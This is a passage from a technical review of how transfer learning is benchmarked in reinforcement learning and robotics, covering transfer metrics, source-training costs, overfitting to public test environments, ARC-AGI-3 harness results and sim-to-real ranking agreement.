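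Here task j comes earlier in the sequence than task i, so the agent has not yet trained on task i at either point. This measure, called zero-shot forward transfer, is a jumpstart divided by a scale. In the worked example, if practice on the source raised A's return on the target from 0 to 40, A would score 40/90 = 0.44 and B would score 0. If returns were success rates, Continual World's formula would give A 0.55 and B 0.40. Both measures are called "forward transfer", but only Continual World's rewards a method that makes learning faster without improving the start.

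The denominator causes a further problem because it comes from the agent's own run. If A's return had stalled at 50 instead of 90, its score would have risen from 0.44 to 0.80. An agent can therefore look better at transfer by learning the target task badly. The score is also unreliable when the agent barely learns, since the denominator is then tiny. This affected CORA's household tasks, where Powers and colleagues found low returns overall and warned that the transfer scores were less meaningful. Their averages on those tasks, from three runs, range from −0.47 to +0.54 (the paper prints these ten times larger to save space). On sequences of Atari and Procgen games, the averages are close to zero, which the researchers expected for Procgen because its games have little in common.

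DARPA's second programme, Lifelong Learning Machines, also used a jumpstart measure. It began in 2018 and supported five research groups, each with its own environment: a simulated home, a drone simulator, a driving simulator, an exploration game and StarCraft 2. In *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems*, Baker, New and colleagues (2023) define forward transfer as performance on a new task after learning another task, divided by performance on the new task before learning the other. A value above 1 counts as positive transfer. They chose this measure because they wanted one number that worked in any domain, and analysing whole learning curves could take substantial computation.

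The ratio again depends on where the zero point is set. Method A's return before source training is 0, so its score would be 40/0, which is undefined. With 50 added to every return, the score would be 90/50 = 1.8. The programme's rules require researchers to preprocess their raw scores, but the preprocessing then becomes part of the measure, so laboratories have to agree on that too.

Baker and colleagues concluded early in the programme that one measure would not be enough, and their final set has five. These are forward transfer, backward transfer (the effect of a new task on an old one), how well the system maintains its performance, and how its final performance and learning speed compare with those of an expert trained on a single task. In one experiment, which involved recognising household objects rather than reinforcement learning, two systems had almost identical forward transfer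 (1.01 and 1.00). But the second learned about twice as efficiently as the first relative to single-task experts (3.40 against 1.61), and it forgot far more. The researchers also tried to measure how quickly a system recovers after a drop in performance, but did not find a formula that worked.

The programme got five groups with very different problems to report the same quantities. It did not try to decide which system was best, and Baker and colleagues say that each environment called for different learning strategies. They still found no agreed standard for assessing such systems across environments.

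### Charging for source training

None of the scores so far counts the source training. Whether to count it is a separate choice from which measure to use. Taylor and Stone distinguish total-time scoring, which counts the source training, from target-time scoring, which counts only training on the target. Narvekar, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, call these strong and weak transfer.

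Suppose method A trained on its source task for 600 episodes and method B for 300. To reach a return of 80 on the target, A needs 600 + 400 = 1,000 episodes in total, B needs 300 + 480 = 780, and the scratch learner needs 800. A, the fastest of the three under target-time scoring, is now the slowest, and B beats the scratch learner by only 20 episodes.

A one-off comparison is harsh on transfer, because the agent may use its source training again. If it helps equally with several target tasks, each learned separately, the cost is spread over all of them:

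break-even number of target tasks = source cost / episodes saved per target task

A uses 600 episodes for source training and saves 400 per task, so it breaks even after 600/400 = 1.5 tasks and saves episodes overall from the second task. B uses 300 and saves 320 per task, so it breaks even after 300/320 = 0.94 tasks and saves episodes overall from the first. The table gives the total number of episodes, including source training, needed to reach a return of 80 on every task.

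| Target tasks | Scratch | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 1,000 | 780 |
| 2 | 1,600 | 1,400 | 1,260 |
| 4 | 3,200 | 2,200 | 2,220 |
| 10 | 8,000 | 4,600 | 5,100 |

B requires the least total training for up to three tasks, and A requires the least for four or more. At a threshold of 95, though, A isn't worthwhile for any number of tasks because it never reaches the threshold.

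The result also depends on the unit. Narvekar and colleagues list processor time, elapsed time, episodes and actions as possible units. Suppose A's source episodes last 50 steps, while B's source episodes and all the target episodes last 200. For a single target task, A then needs 110,000 steps, B needs 156,000 and the scratch learner needs 160,000. Counting steps instead of episodes moves A from last place to first. Source tasks are often simpler and shorter than the target, so the choice of unit is likely to matter in practice.

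Source training is easy to count in time to threshold but awkward to count in total reward. One option that Narvekar and colleagues describe is to shift the transfer agent's curve to the right by the length of its source training. After 1,000 episodes, including source training, B has then spent 700 on the target and collected 40,000, compared with 50,000 for the scratch learner. B never makes up this shortfall, even though it reaches 80 first. Another option is to plot how well the agent's policy would do on the target during source training. This counts the return of 40 that A reaches before target training begins, but it requires running the target task many more times.

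The appropriate score depends on why the agent did the source training. Taylor and Stone suggest total time, which includes source training, when a person sets easier tasks only to help the agent learn a hard one, since those tasks are worthwhile only if they shorten training overall. They suggest target time, which excludes source training, for an autonomous agent that reuses experience it already has. Most methods in their survey relied on a person to guide the transfer, which puts them in the first case, but still left source training out of the score.

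Target-time scoring leaves out the source training, which makes any transfer method look better, so people who develop methods or sell pretrained models have reason to prefer it. It is also the right choice for someone who downloads a trained policy and doesn't have to do the source training. A company that has to train one robot for one job should care about total time, and so should anyone deciding whether to fund the source training.

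### Pretraining, mappings and tuning

Source episodes are easy to count, but scores rarely include the other work and computation that transfer requires, as in the experiment with Pong and Breakout. Mittel and colleagues decided by hand which of the six actions in Pong corresponded to which of the four in Breakout. Training the network that translates images between the games would have taken about six hours per pass through the data on their graphics card, on top of a great deal of manual preparation, so they used one that another group had already trained. They also had to find a good mixture of real and translated frames by experimenting on the target game. The best mixture reached the threshold in 116 fewer epochs than the agent without transfer, which needed 435, but the four mixtures they tried took 2,294 epochs altogether.

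None of this is improper, and a fair comparison that counts tuning for the transfer method would also count it for the scratch learner. But if a benchmark reports only the 116 epochs saved, a method that works at the first attempt gets the same score as one that needed a long search. The effort behind the action mapping is harder to measure, because it may have taken a person ten minutes to work out, while an autonomous agent might need thousands of episodes to discover it.

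Pretraining takes the most data and computation. Suppose that a pretrained robot policy took the equivalent of ten million episodes to produce and saves 500 episodes on each target task. It would have to be used on 20,000 tasks to save as many episodes as pretraining took. A model that thousands of laboratories download could plausibly reach that number, but a test with ten tasks could not. In practice, this calculation is rarely possible, because the web data behind a vision-language-action policy don't come in episodes and its developers may not publish how much computation they used.

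One solution is to give both sides of the comparison the same pretraining. *Lifelong Learning Metrics* (New, Baker and colleagues, 2022) does this for the Lifelong Learning Machines programme, using definitions settled by working groups from the research teams and the evaluators. It divides an agent's life into a stage before deployment, which may include pretraining, and a stage after it. The transfer scores cover only the second stage. The single-task experts used for comparison go through the same first stage, so the scores measure what the agent gained from its later tasks, not from pretraining.

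Using a single-task expert with the same pretraining as the reference agent works well for comparing two versions of one system. It is less useful for comparing systems from different laboratories, because each has its own pretraining and therefore its own reference agent. A strong pretrained model can even lower the score, since its single-task expert already learns quickly and other tasks have less to add. Testing whether the pretraining itself was worthwhile requires a reference agent without it, and the comparison must then include the resources used for pretraining.

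### Proposals from 2026

Proposals from 2026 address these problems through fuller reporting and matched resources. Stulp and colleagues recommend that robotics benchmarks standardise measures of success before any learning on the target, success after a small number of examples, the gain from transfer, and how well the robot retains its earlier skills. They also ask for both raw performance and the resources used in adaptation. Reporting raw performance avoids some of the traps described above, because readers can see when a large gain merely reflects a weak starting point. But Stulp and colleagues do not give a formula for the gain, so a gain of 0.4 could mean different things on two benchmarks that both follow their advice.

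*Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* is a survey about robots that revise their own learning procedures, for example by changing how they select data. Before a revised procedure can count as better, the survey requires the old and new versions to start with the same policy and memory, have the same resource limits, and face independent tests. It proposes two experiments. In the first, both procedures receive identical data, so any difference comes from how they use it. In the second, each collects its own data, so the comparison also covers how well they collect it.

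The same design would suit transfer. In the worked example, B might learn faster because its network is easier to train on the target or because its earlier practice leads it to try more useful actions. Running both experiments would separate these explanations, which no formula applied to the learning curves can do. This would require a second set of training runs and an agreed way of matching budgets that may include robot time, computation and human help.

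### One score or several

Several scores are useful because different users need different things from transfer. A robot that must work safely from its first minute needs a good jumpstart, so its owner should choose A. Someone with plenty of training time who needs near-perfect performance should choose B. Taylor and Stone recommend reporting multiple measures for this reason and doubt that a complete ranking of transfer methods is possible. Continual World gives their view some support, since on forward transfer alone, a method that forgets nearly everything would have scored the same as one that forgets almost nothing.

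The case for a single score is that, with several, developers can present almost any method as the best. A's developers could truthfully claim that it wins on jumpstart, time to reach 80 and total reward over 1,000 episodes, while B's could claim the same for final performance, time to reach 95 and total reward over 3,000 episodes. The survey of 270 papers described earlier found that few transfer papers report all the common measures, so readers often can't tell whether the missing ones would have changed the result. If a benchmark fixes one main score in advance, developers no longer choose which measure decides the comparison. But a single score gives researchers a target to optimise, so any fault in its formula will shape the methods they develop.

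Benchmarks would probably work best with one main score for each stated use, and with the threshold, length of training and unit of resource use all fixed before anyone submits a result. A benchmark for robots that learn many related jobs could measure the total resources needed to reach a set success rate on ten tasks, including those used in source training. One for people who download pretrained policies could count only the resources used on the target task. Each ranking would then be useful to a particular group of users, and nobody would need to claim that it measures transfer in general.

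Laboratories should also publish the full learning curves for both the transfer agent and the scratch learner, and report the resources used for the source tasks in several units. Anyone could then calculate the other measures, including new ones. The resource records matter most, because a later reader can recompute an area from a published curve but cannot recover source training, failed settings or hours of human help that the laboratory never recorded.

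## Public and hidden test environments

Even when the score is agreed in advance, developers can tune their algorithms to a public simulator, because anyone with a copy can run the test as often as they like before publishing a result. Organisers can hide the test environments instead, but then someone has to keep them secret and run every entry.

### How tuning becomes overfitting

In supervised learning, designers have limited data and cannot be sure what the test examples will look like, so they have to build a system that can handle a range of possibilities. Whiteson and colleagues argue that a public simulator removes this uncertainty. Designers can try any number of state representations, starting values and learning rates, and they learn more about the test environment from each attempt. They end up fitting the learning algorithm itself to the test, as well as the policy it produces.

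Suppose 1,000 versions of an algorithm are equally good, each opening drawers 60% of the time on average. A version's success rate on any one drawer varies around that average with a standard deviation of ten points. A designer who tries all 1,000 on the public test drawer and submits the best will score about 92%, but the same version will average 60% on new drawers. If the test instead averages over 25 public drawers, the best version will score about 66%, much closer to its true average.

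In Mountain Car, an old test problem, an underpowered car in a valley has to rock back and forth to build up enough speed to climb out. Researchers have long known the best policy. *Generalized Domains for Empirical Evaluations in Reinforcement Learning* (Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues, 2009) gives the extreme example of a hypothetical "learning algorithm" that uses this policy from the first episode and never changes it. No real learner could beat it on Mountain Car, but it cannot learn and would fail on almost any other task.

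Evaluation overfitting means doing well in a test but not in the target distribution, which is the range of conditions the algorithm is meant for. One type is data overfitting, where what the agent has learned fits one sample of data but fails on fresh data from the same environment. Another is environment overfitting, described earlier, where the learning algorithm itself is overfitted to the environment.

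Customisation is sometimes reasonable. A company that makes only drawers with bar handles, for example, can build an algorithm that relies on them. Whiteson and colleagues call this fitting, because the algorithm sacrifices performance only on environments outside its target distribution. It becomes overfitting if the algorithm relies on a quirk of the one drawer in the test and does worse on the company's other drawers. A benchmark has to state its target distribution to distinguish fitting from overfitting, and a single test environment doesn't specify one.

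Whiteson and colleagues want tests that work even if a designer cares only about the score, so they assume such a designer. But they think that most bias is unintentional. For example, a researcher who has worked on Mountain Car for years can't easily forget what works there.

### Open, secret and two-level designs

Their remedy is to test on many environments drawn from a distribution. In the open version, the distribution is public:

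1. The organisers publish a set of environments and the probability of drawing each one.
2. Designers draw as many environments as they like and tune their agents on them.
3. For every test trial, the organisers draw a new environment, which no designer could have known in advance.

The helicopter-hovering task of the Reinforcement Learning Competition used such a distribution. The agent had to keep a simulated helicopter as close as possible to a fixed point while the wind changed from trial to trial, without being told how. Several of the same researchers helped to organise the 2008 competition, and they wanted entrants to submit agents that learned during the test instead of hard-coded controllers.

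Designers can still exploit a public distribution. A designer could prepare one controller for each of ten wind speeds and use the first few episodes of a trial to find the best one. This is legitimate under the open design, and it may even be good engineering if the published winds match the real ones. But the organisers may know little about real winds. If they publish speeds of up to 5 metres per second and real gusts reach 10, an agent can do very well in the test and crash outdoors. Whiteson and colleagues use the term "uncertainty overfitting" for cases where an agent suits the published distribution but not the true one, which the organisers could only approximate.

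The secret design protects against overfitting by hiding the distribution of environments from the designers. They tune their agents on a fixed set of environments, and the organisers then test the agents on new ones drawn from the same distribution. The organisers don't need to write the distribution down, as long as they can produce examples from it. An agent fitted too closely to the tuning environments will do badly on the new ones.

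The two-level design gives similar protection without secrecy by using a distribution over distributions. In the helicopter task, each distribution could describe the winds at one site. For each round of the test, the organisers draw a site, and the agent makes a series of flights there, each in a different wind. The agent can learn about the site as well as the wind on each flight. Pooling all the flights into one distribution would discard what flights at the same site have in common. The drawback is that the design needs many trials, since 50 flights at each of 20 sites come to 1,000 for every agent.

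Secret tests protect better against overfitting than open ones, but they are less convenient because designers can't run them themselves and must rely on a neutral host that everyone trusts. Whiteson and colleagues thought secret tests feasible for a competition, where all the entries arrive at about the same time, but probably infeasible for comparing agents over several years, because the tests would have to stay secret the whole time. With an open test, a laboratory can compare its agent with one from five years ago.

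### The tile-coding experiment

Whiteson and colleagues illustrated the open design with tile coding, a method that divides the range of each state variable, such as the car's position, into cells and learns values for them. The programmer normally supplies the range. If the range is far too wide, nearly all the states the agent visits fall into a few cells, and the agent cannot tell them apart. An adaptive version starts with the range of values it has observed and stretches its cells whenever a new value falls outside that range.

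On one public environment, the adaptive version has no advantage, because a designer can find the right range by trial and error. So the researchers created random variants of Mountain Car and two other standard problems, Acrobot and Puddle World. The variants differed in how noisy the movements were, in whether the starting state was fixed, and in how the observations were scaled and distorted, which changed their ranges dramatically. The experiment compared three kinds of agent:

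- The adaptive agent found the range for itself.
- The baseline agent used one fixed range, wide enough for every variant.
- The "cheater" knew the exact range for each variant.

For each kind of agent and each problem, they tried 3,024 combinations of settings on 25 variants, then tested the best combination on 100 new variants. The adaptive agent did significantly better than the baseline on all three problems and roughly matched the cheater. Tuning each kind of agent on each problem took about 5.3 billion steps (75,600 trials of 70,000 steps each), which shows how much practice a simulator allows.

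The researchers say they chose the variants to favour adaptation, so the result is not evidence that real tasks require adaptation. It does show that testing on many environments can reward a useful ability that testing on one would miss.

Pooling the three problems created another difficulty because their returns are on different scales. Mountain Car gives −1 per step but could just as well give −1,000, and would then dominate any average. Whiteson and colleagues therefore also counted how often one agent beat another on the same variant. On the pooled problems, the adaptive agent with the best average did significantly worse on this count than another adaptive agent.

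### Sonic and the Retro Contest

*Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018) describes a transfer benchmark that OpenAI built from 58 levels of three *Sonic the Hedgehog* video games. OpenAI chose 11 test levels at random from parts of the games that had other levels in the training set, so the test contains mostly familiar objects in new layouts. An agent may train on the other 47 levels for any length of time. It then gets one million steps on each test level, about 18.5 hours of game time, and its score is the average return over all episodes played in those steps. The maximum score is between 9,000 and 10,000.

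| Learner | Trained from scratch on each test level | Trained on the other levels first |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1,489 | 3,128 |
| Rainbow | 2,749 | 2,969 |
| JERK (ignores the screen) | 1,904 | – |
| People | – | 7,438 |

Transfer more than doubled PPO's score but raised Rainbow's by only 8%, which could be noise. The best agent with transfer scored 14% higher than the best agent without it. Human players had two hours of practice on the training levels and one hour on each test level.

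JERK is a milder version of the Mountain Car "learner". It runs right, jumps at random, backs up when it gets stuck, and increasingly replays the button presses that earned the most reward. Its designers knew how Sonic levels work, so this simple script beat PPO trained from scratch, even though the benchmark randomly delays some button presses to discourage scripted solutions.

All 11 test levels are public, so only good faith prevents a designer from tuning on them. OpenAI therefore made new, hidden levels for its Retro Contest. According to OpenAI's *Retro Contest* (2018), 229 teams submitted about 20 entries each over two months. After each entry, the team saw a score and a video of its agent on one of five test levels. Because this feedback made overfitting easy, OpenAI retested the ten leading teams on 11 unseen levels, three times each. The ranking changed only a little, which suggests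 that the leaders had not badly overfitted to the five levels.

The winning team scored 4,692, against 4,070 for OpenAI's PPO agent with transfer. The second-placed team scored 4,446 without transfer. It had tuned Rainbow from scratch and had found that training on the other levels first made its agent worse. OpenAI's untuned Rainbow scored 3,498 from scratch and 3,843 with transfer, so this team gained 948 points from tuning and small changes to the network, while OpenAI gained 345 from transfer. The third-placed team had trained on levels from additional Sonic games, so the entrants did not all use the same source tasks. The hidden levels made the contest fair, but the ranking is weak evidence of which team's agent transferred best.

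The contest also shows why scores on hidden tests are hard to compare over time. OpenAI's PPO agent with transfer averaged 3,128 on the levels in the technical report and 4,070 on those in the final. That difference is larger than the gap between the winner and the baseline, so a useful comparison between old and new agents requires running them on the same levels.

### Memorised training levels

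Whiteson and colleagues expected data overfitting to be a minor concern in reinforcement learning, since a simulator can always supply fresh data. This holds for a single environment, but an agent trained on a limited number of levels can memorise them, much as a classifier memorises labelled examples. Nichol and colleagues saw signs of this in Sonic. After about 50 million steps of joint training, PPO stopped improving on the test levels but kept improving on the training levels.

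Other researchers found the same problem at about that time. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) cites a study by Justesen and colleagues in which agents regularly overfitted to their training levels. It also cites one by Farebrother and colleagues in which L2 regularisation and dropout, two standard remedies from supervised learning, helped. The Sonic training set turned out to be too small. According to *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), agents struggled to generalise from so few levels, which made progress hard to measure and led researchers to generate levels by program.

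### ARC-AGI-3: hidden games for general models

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, is the most prominent benchmark with hidden interactive environments. It has small puzzle games on a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells. The agent receives no instructions and has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal by playing. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) divides the games into 25 public ones for demonstration, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private ones for an annual competition.

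ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* compares the number of actions an agent needs on each level with the number a typical first-time human player needs. The human number is divided by the agent's, and the result is squared to give the level score, with a cap for agents that need far fewer actions than people. Later levels count for more. For example, people might need 10 actions for each of a game's five levels. An agent that takes 10, 10, 20 and 20 actions on the first four and never finishes the fifth scores (1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.25)/15, or about 32%, although it has completed 80% of the levels.

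The score measures how efficiently an agent learns a new game, given everything it learned before. It compares the agent with people rather than with an agent that learns from scratch, so it does not measure the gain from transfer.

The foundation made the private games harder than the public ones and gave them different mechanics. It had learned from its two earlier benchmarks, which used static puzzles, that keeping the test tasks hidden doesn't work if they closely resemble the public ones. A developer can generate millions of similar puzzles and train a model on them, so that the model has little to work out during the test. The foundation believes this happened, intentionally or not. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 correctly named the colours that the puzzles' numbers stand for, although the prompt had not mentioned colours. Unity's *Announcing Obstacle Tower Challenge winners and open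 source release* describes a contest that would have the same weakness, because its 100 training towers and five test towers were built by the same rules.

ARC-AGI-3 also resembles the two-level design. Each game has its own rules, and the agent can use what it learns on early levels in later ones. The main differences are that people build the games by hand, the levels get steadily harder instead of being drawn at random, and designers can't sample new games for practice.

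Scores on the public games are weak evidence of ability. The foundation released a program that gets 100% on all of them by replaying human moves, the same trick as in Mountain Car. In July 2026, Zeng, Wang and colleagues reported in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95% on the public games with their harness, the software that passes observations to the model and manages its memory. Without the harness, the model scored 13% on the public games and 8% on the semi-private ones. They also reran every game that scored below 80, using a higher reasoning setting, and kept the better result, which a single attempt at an unseen game would not allow.

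An experiment by the foundation shows how unevenly such software transfers. Researchers built harnesses using only three public games, and the foundation then tested the harnesses on the rest. With one harness, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97% on a variant of one game and stayed at 0% on another. The foundation concludes that success on seen games does not carry over to unseen ones. But the game on which the model scored 97% was also not among the three, so the harness did transfer, though unpredictably.

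Even when the games are hidden, the rest of the protocol still has to be standardised. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of GPT-5.6's low score to the official harness, which did not keep the model's reasoning from one move to the next or compact long conversations. ARC Prize had planned to report results from only one minimal setup, but since September it has published results from two, as *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains. With the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes, while the provider adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning. Faisal (2026) reports the latest scores in *ARC Prize 2026*.

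| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (at launch) | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

Both columns are defensible. The standard harness runs every company's model the same way, while the adapter runs each model as its developer intended. But a reader who sees only the standard harness results will think that GPT-6.2 Astra still fails a good part of the test, and one who sees only the adapter results will think the test is solved.

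Secrecy also limits who can take part. To test a commercial model, ARC Prize has to send the games to the developer's servers, at a small risk of a leak. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition*, the competition avoids this by running entries on the organisers' hardware without internet access, so the strongest models can't be tested on the best-guarded games. Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, and nobody claimed the $700,000 prize for a perfect score. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, reached 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard by compressing an open model enough to run on a single graphics card for nine hours. These scores can't be compared with those in the table because the games and hardware are different.

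Academic researchers often have to use the public games. *Schema* (2026), a paper on Zeng and colleagues' harness, uses all 25 because the organisers don't release the others for general academic use. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports a competition score of 16.53 on hidden games as well as results on public games. The competition score gives later levels more weight and the public results are unweighted, so even the two sets of results within this paper are not on the same scale.

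One clear benefit of public games is that many people can find their faults. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports nearly a million submitted results on them, which helped the organisers improve the scoring. In at least one level, for example, an unlucky early choice could prevent a player from achieving the lowest number of actions, however well they played afterwards. A fault like that could go unnoticed for much longer in a game that only a few people are allowed to see.

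Whiteson and colleagues worried that organisers could not keep test environments secret long enough to compare agents over the years. On ARC-AGI-3, models improved faster than the hidden environments were likely to leak. The best official score rose from 0.5% to 99.9% in about six months, and the foundation plans to release a successor in early 2027. The new benchmark will separate the strongest models again, but its scores can't be compared with the old ones unless somebody also runs the older models on it.

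## Domains without an adequate simulator: copied and centrally hosted hardware

Laboratories can copy a simulator exactly, but not a physical object such as a drawer with worn rails. If a test needs real hardware, laboratories have to build matching set-ups or share one.

Benchmarks need real hardware in domains where rankings in the available simulators do not reliably predict rankings in reality. A simulator can look realistic and be useful for training, yet still fail this test. But a simulator in which every policy scores ten points lower than on the real robot is good enough for choosing between policies, because it keeps them in the right order.

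### How well simulated rankings match real ones

To check a simulator, researchers run the same policies in it and on the robot, then compare the success rates. Pearson correlation measures how close the paired scores lie to a straight line, while Spearman correlation compares only their order. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, added mean maximum rank violation, which reflects how much a wrong order matters. For each policy, it takes the largest difference in real success rate between that policy and any other that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it. It then averages these differences over all policies.

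Suppose three policies succeed in 80%, 50% and 45% of real attempts. A simulator that reverses the ranking of the last two has a rank violation of (0 + 0.05 + 0.05)/3 = 0.03, and one that reverses the ranking of the first two has (0.30 + 0.30 + 0)/3 = 0.20. The Spearman correlation is 0.5 in both cases, although only the second error would lead a laboratory to choose a much worse policy.

Li and colleagues built SIMPLER, a set of simulated versions of two common robot set-ups. They placed photographs of the real background behind the simulated objects and adjusted the simulated arm until it reproduced recorded movements. For six policies on one of the robots, the Pearson correlation between simulated and real results averaged 0.924, and the rank violation averaged 0.056. This was a fairly easy test, since three of the six were the same policy at the beginning of training, 15% of the way through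 and at the end.

Later tests of SIMPLER were less favourable. In *AutoEval*, Zhou, Atreya and colleagues (2025) ran six policies both in SIMPLER and on a real arm. The simulator matched reality well for opening a drawer. But one policy that did very poorly at putting a toy aubergine in a sink in simulation had a high success rate on the real arm.

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three simulators with 1,115 attempts on a real arm. The researchers tested five vision-language-action policies on nine tabletop tasks, changed the scenes or instructions in four ways, and ranked the policies under each change. The table gives the Spearman correlation between the simulated and real rankings.

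| What changed | SIMPLER | VLA-Arena | REALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance of the scene | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| Positions of objects | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Wording of the instruction | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Objects to handle | – | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.575 | 0.70 |

VLA-Arena's ranking of the policies matched the real one perfectly when the wording changed, but was unrelated to it when the appearance changed. REALM had the best average. It was also the only simulator in which new objects did the most harm and changes in appearance the least, as on the real robot.

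These figures are rough. A random ordering of five policies reaches a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. With nine tasks and five real attempts at each, a policy's real success rate under one kind of change has a standard error of up to seven percentage points, so even a perfect simulator would sometimes disagree with the measured ranking. SIMPLER was also designed to imitate two robot arms other than the one used in the real attempts, which may partly explain its low score.

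REALM's average correlation rose to 0.875 when the policies first received a little training in the simulator. This helps a developer choose a policy, but it complicates a transfer benchmark, because the scores are no longer zero-shot once the policies have trained in the test environment.

Newer simulators that start from the real test scene reportedly agree more closely with real-world results. *RoboWorld* (2026) replaces the robot and its surroundings with a learned video model that begins from images of real evaluations. According to *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), its scores for eight policies had a Pearson correlation of 0.989 with a real-world leaderboard. In *DREAM* (2026), a reconstruction of the real scene ranked three policies correctly on both tasks tested, although simulated success was usually 7 to 14 points too low. *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026) reports that the better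 of two policies also did better in a reconstruction in eight of nine comparisons. In the ninth, one policy succeeded in 40% of real attempts and 37.5% of simulated ones, while the other succeeded in 35% of real attempts and 73.75% of simulated ones.

SIMPLER still gives mixed results. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) compares SIMPLER's ranking of five policies with published real-world results and finds a Kendall's tau of 0.60, which means SIMPLER orders eight of the ten pairs correctly.

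Robot manipulation is therefore a borderline case. Simulators can often rank policies that clearly differ, especially in a scene rebuilt from the real one. But laboratories can check this only by running policies on the real robot, and agreement in one scene does not guarantee agreement after the changes that a transfer test introduces. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes SureSim, a method that combines a few real trials with many simulated ones, and notes that the simulated runs added no precision when they predicted the real ones poorly.

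### Occupied buildings and medical treatment

A robot can at least try again from nearly the same starting position, but an occupied building never has the same weather and occupant behaviour twice. Simulators such as the one behind Building2Building can test heating controllers on thousands of buildings, but checking the resulting ranking in one real building could take a winter per controller, and each controller would face different weather.

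Medical treatment is even harder to benchmark, because doctors cannot return a patient to the starting condition and try a second treatment. Researchers can randomly assign patients to treatments and compare the groups, but they cannot ethically let an untrained policy experiment on patients to see how fast it learns. Scoring a new policy from existing medical records raises the same problems of off-policy evaluation. Standard hardware would not solve these problems, since the patients and occupants are part of the environment.

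### Copied kits

With a copied kit, every laboratory builds its own set-up from the same instructions. The type of robot, the cameras, the objects and the rules for resetting the scene stay the same across laboratories, but the individual motors, the room and the person who resets the objects still differ.

*REPLAB* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) introduced an early kit with an arm, a camera and a workspace, which cost about $2,000 and took a few hours to assemble. FurnitureBench later prescribed a robot, workspace, objects and procedures for assembly tasks, but *VLA-REPLICA* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this setup as expensive and laborious to reproduce.

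The VLA-REPLICA kit costs about $1,050. A small arm with two cameras works inside a photographer's light box, which keeps the lighting constant. The builder aligns the cameras by overlaying the live picture on a reference image, and positions the objects the same way before every attempt. Two arms of the same model can move differently in response to the same motor command because their motors have different offsets. Each builder therefore calibrates the arm, and software converts the policy's joint angles into commands for that arm.

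The benchmark has ten tasks, such as folding a towel and stacking blocks, with 50 demonstrations of each. Huang and colleagues trained nine policies on these demonstrations. They tested each policy 150 times on the original tasks with new object positions, and 120 times on variants with new colours, numbers of objects or instructions. Someone who had never used the benchmark then built a second set-up elsewhere, and the researchers ran four of the policies there another 360 times in total.

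| Policy | Original tasks, first site | Original tasks, second site | Variants, first site | Variants, second site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 21% | 22% | 8% | 10% |
| SmolVLA | 29% | 28% | 27% | 25% |
| π0 | 32% | 32% | 30% | 33% |
| π0.5 | 53% | 54% | 39% | 38% |

The averages differ by at most three points, and the ranking is the same at both sites. Repeat rounds at the first site had standard deviations of three to eight points, so the close match on the original tasks is probably partly luck. Results on single tasks varied more. For example, π0.5 stacked blocks in 33% of attempts at the first site and 60% at the second, where it had only five attempts. The same team reported both sets of results, so this is not yet an independent replication.

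Another experiment shows why the instructions have to be so detailed. When Huang and colleagues moved the robot's wrist camera 2 centimetres to the left, π0.5's success rate at folding a towel fell from 100% to 40%, and ACT's fell from 60% to 40%. A laboratory that mounted its camera slightly wrong would therefore find the two policies equal on this task.

*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) prescribes a larger station and also offers remote testing. It fixes the positions of the robots, cameras and lights, and uses six tasks on each of three two-armed robots. A policy gets ten attempts at each of the 18 tasks. These 180 attempts took about 3.4 hours for π0.5, including resets. Three people then score each recording without knowing which policy they are watching.

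The best of ten policies, π0.5, succeeded in 12.8% of attempts, while people controlling the same robots always succeeded. When Chen and colleagues repeated the evaluation three times for three of the policies, the standard deviation of the overall success rate was at most 1.3 points. The evaluation is therefore precise enough to identify the best policy, but not to rank the third, fourth and fifth, which succeeded in 8, 7 and 6 of 180 attempts.

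RoboDojo also has a simulated leaderboard. For the ten policies on both leaderboards, the Spearman correlation calculated from the published scores is about 0.58. InternVLA-A1 ranked eighth of the ten in simulation and second on the real robots. The simulated and real tasks differ by design, so this comparison is not a fair test of the simulator, but it does show that the simulated leaderboard can't replace the real one.

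### Centrally hosted robots

With central hosting, every laboratory uses the same physical machines. Laboratories either send code for the host to run or connect a policy running on their own computer.

In the Real Robot Challenge, entrants used robots at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany. Each robot, called a TriFinger, has three fingers around a circular arena and must move an object such as a cube. The 2020 contest had one phase in simulation and then two on the real robots, the first with a cube and the second with a smaller block. *Grasp and Motion Planning for Dexterous Manipulation for the Real Robot Challenge* (Yoneda, Schaff et al., 2021) describes the entry that won both real phases, which relied on planning grasps and movements. Shared hardware can therefore produce a fair ranking of complete systems without showing which one learns or transfers best.

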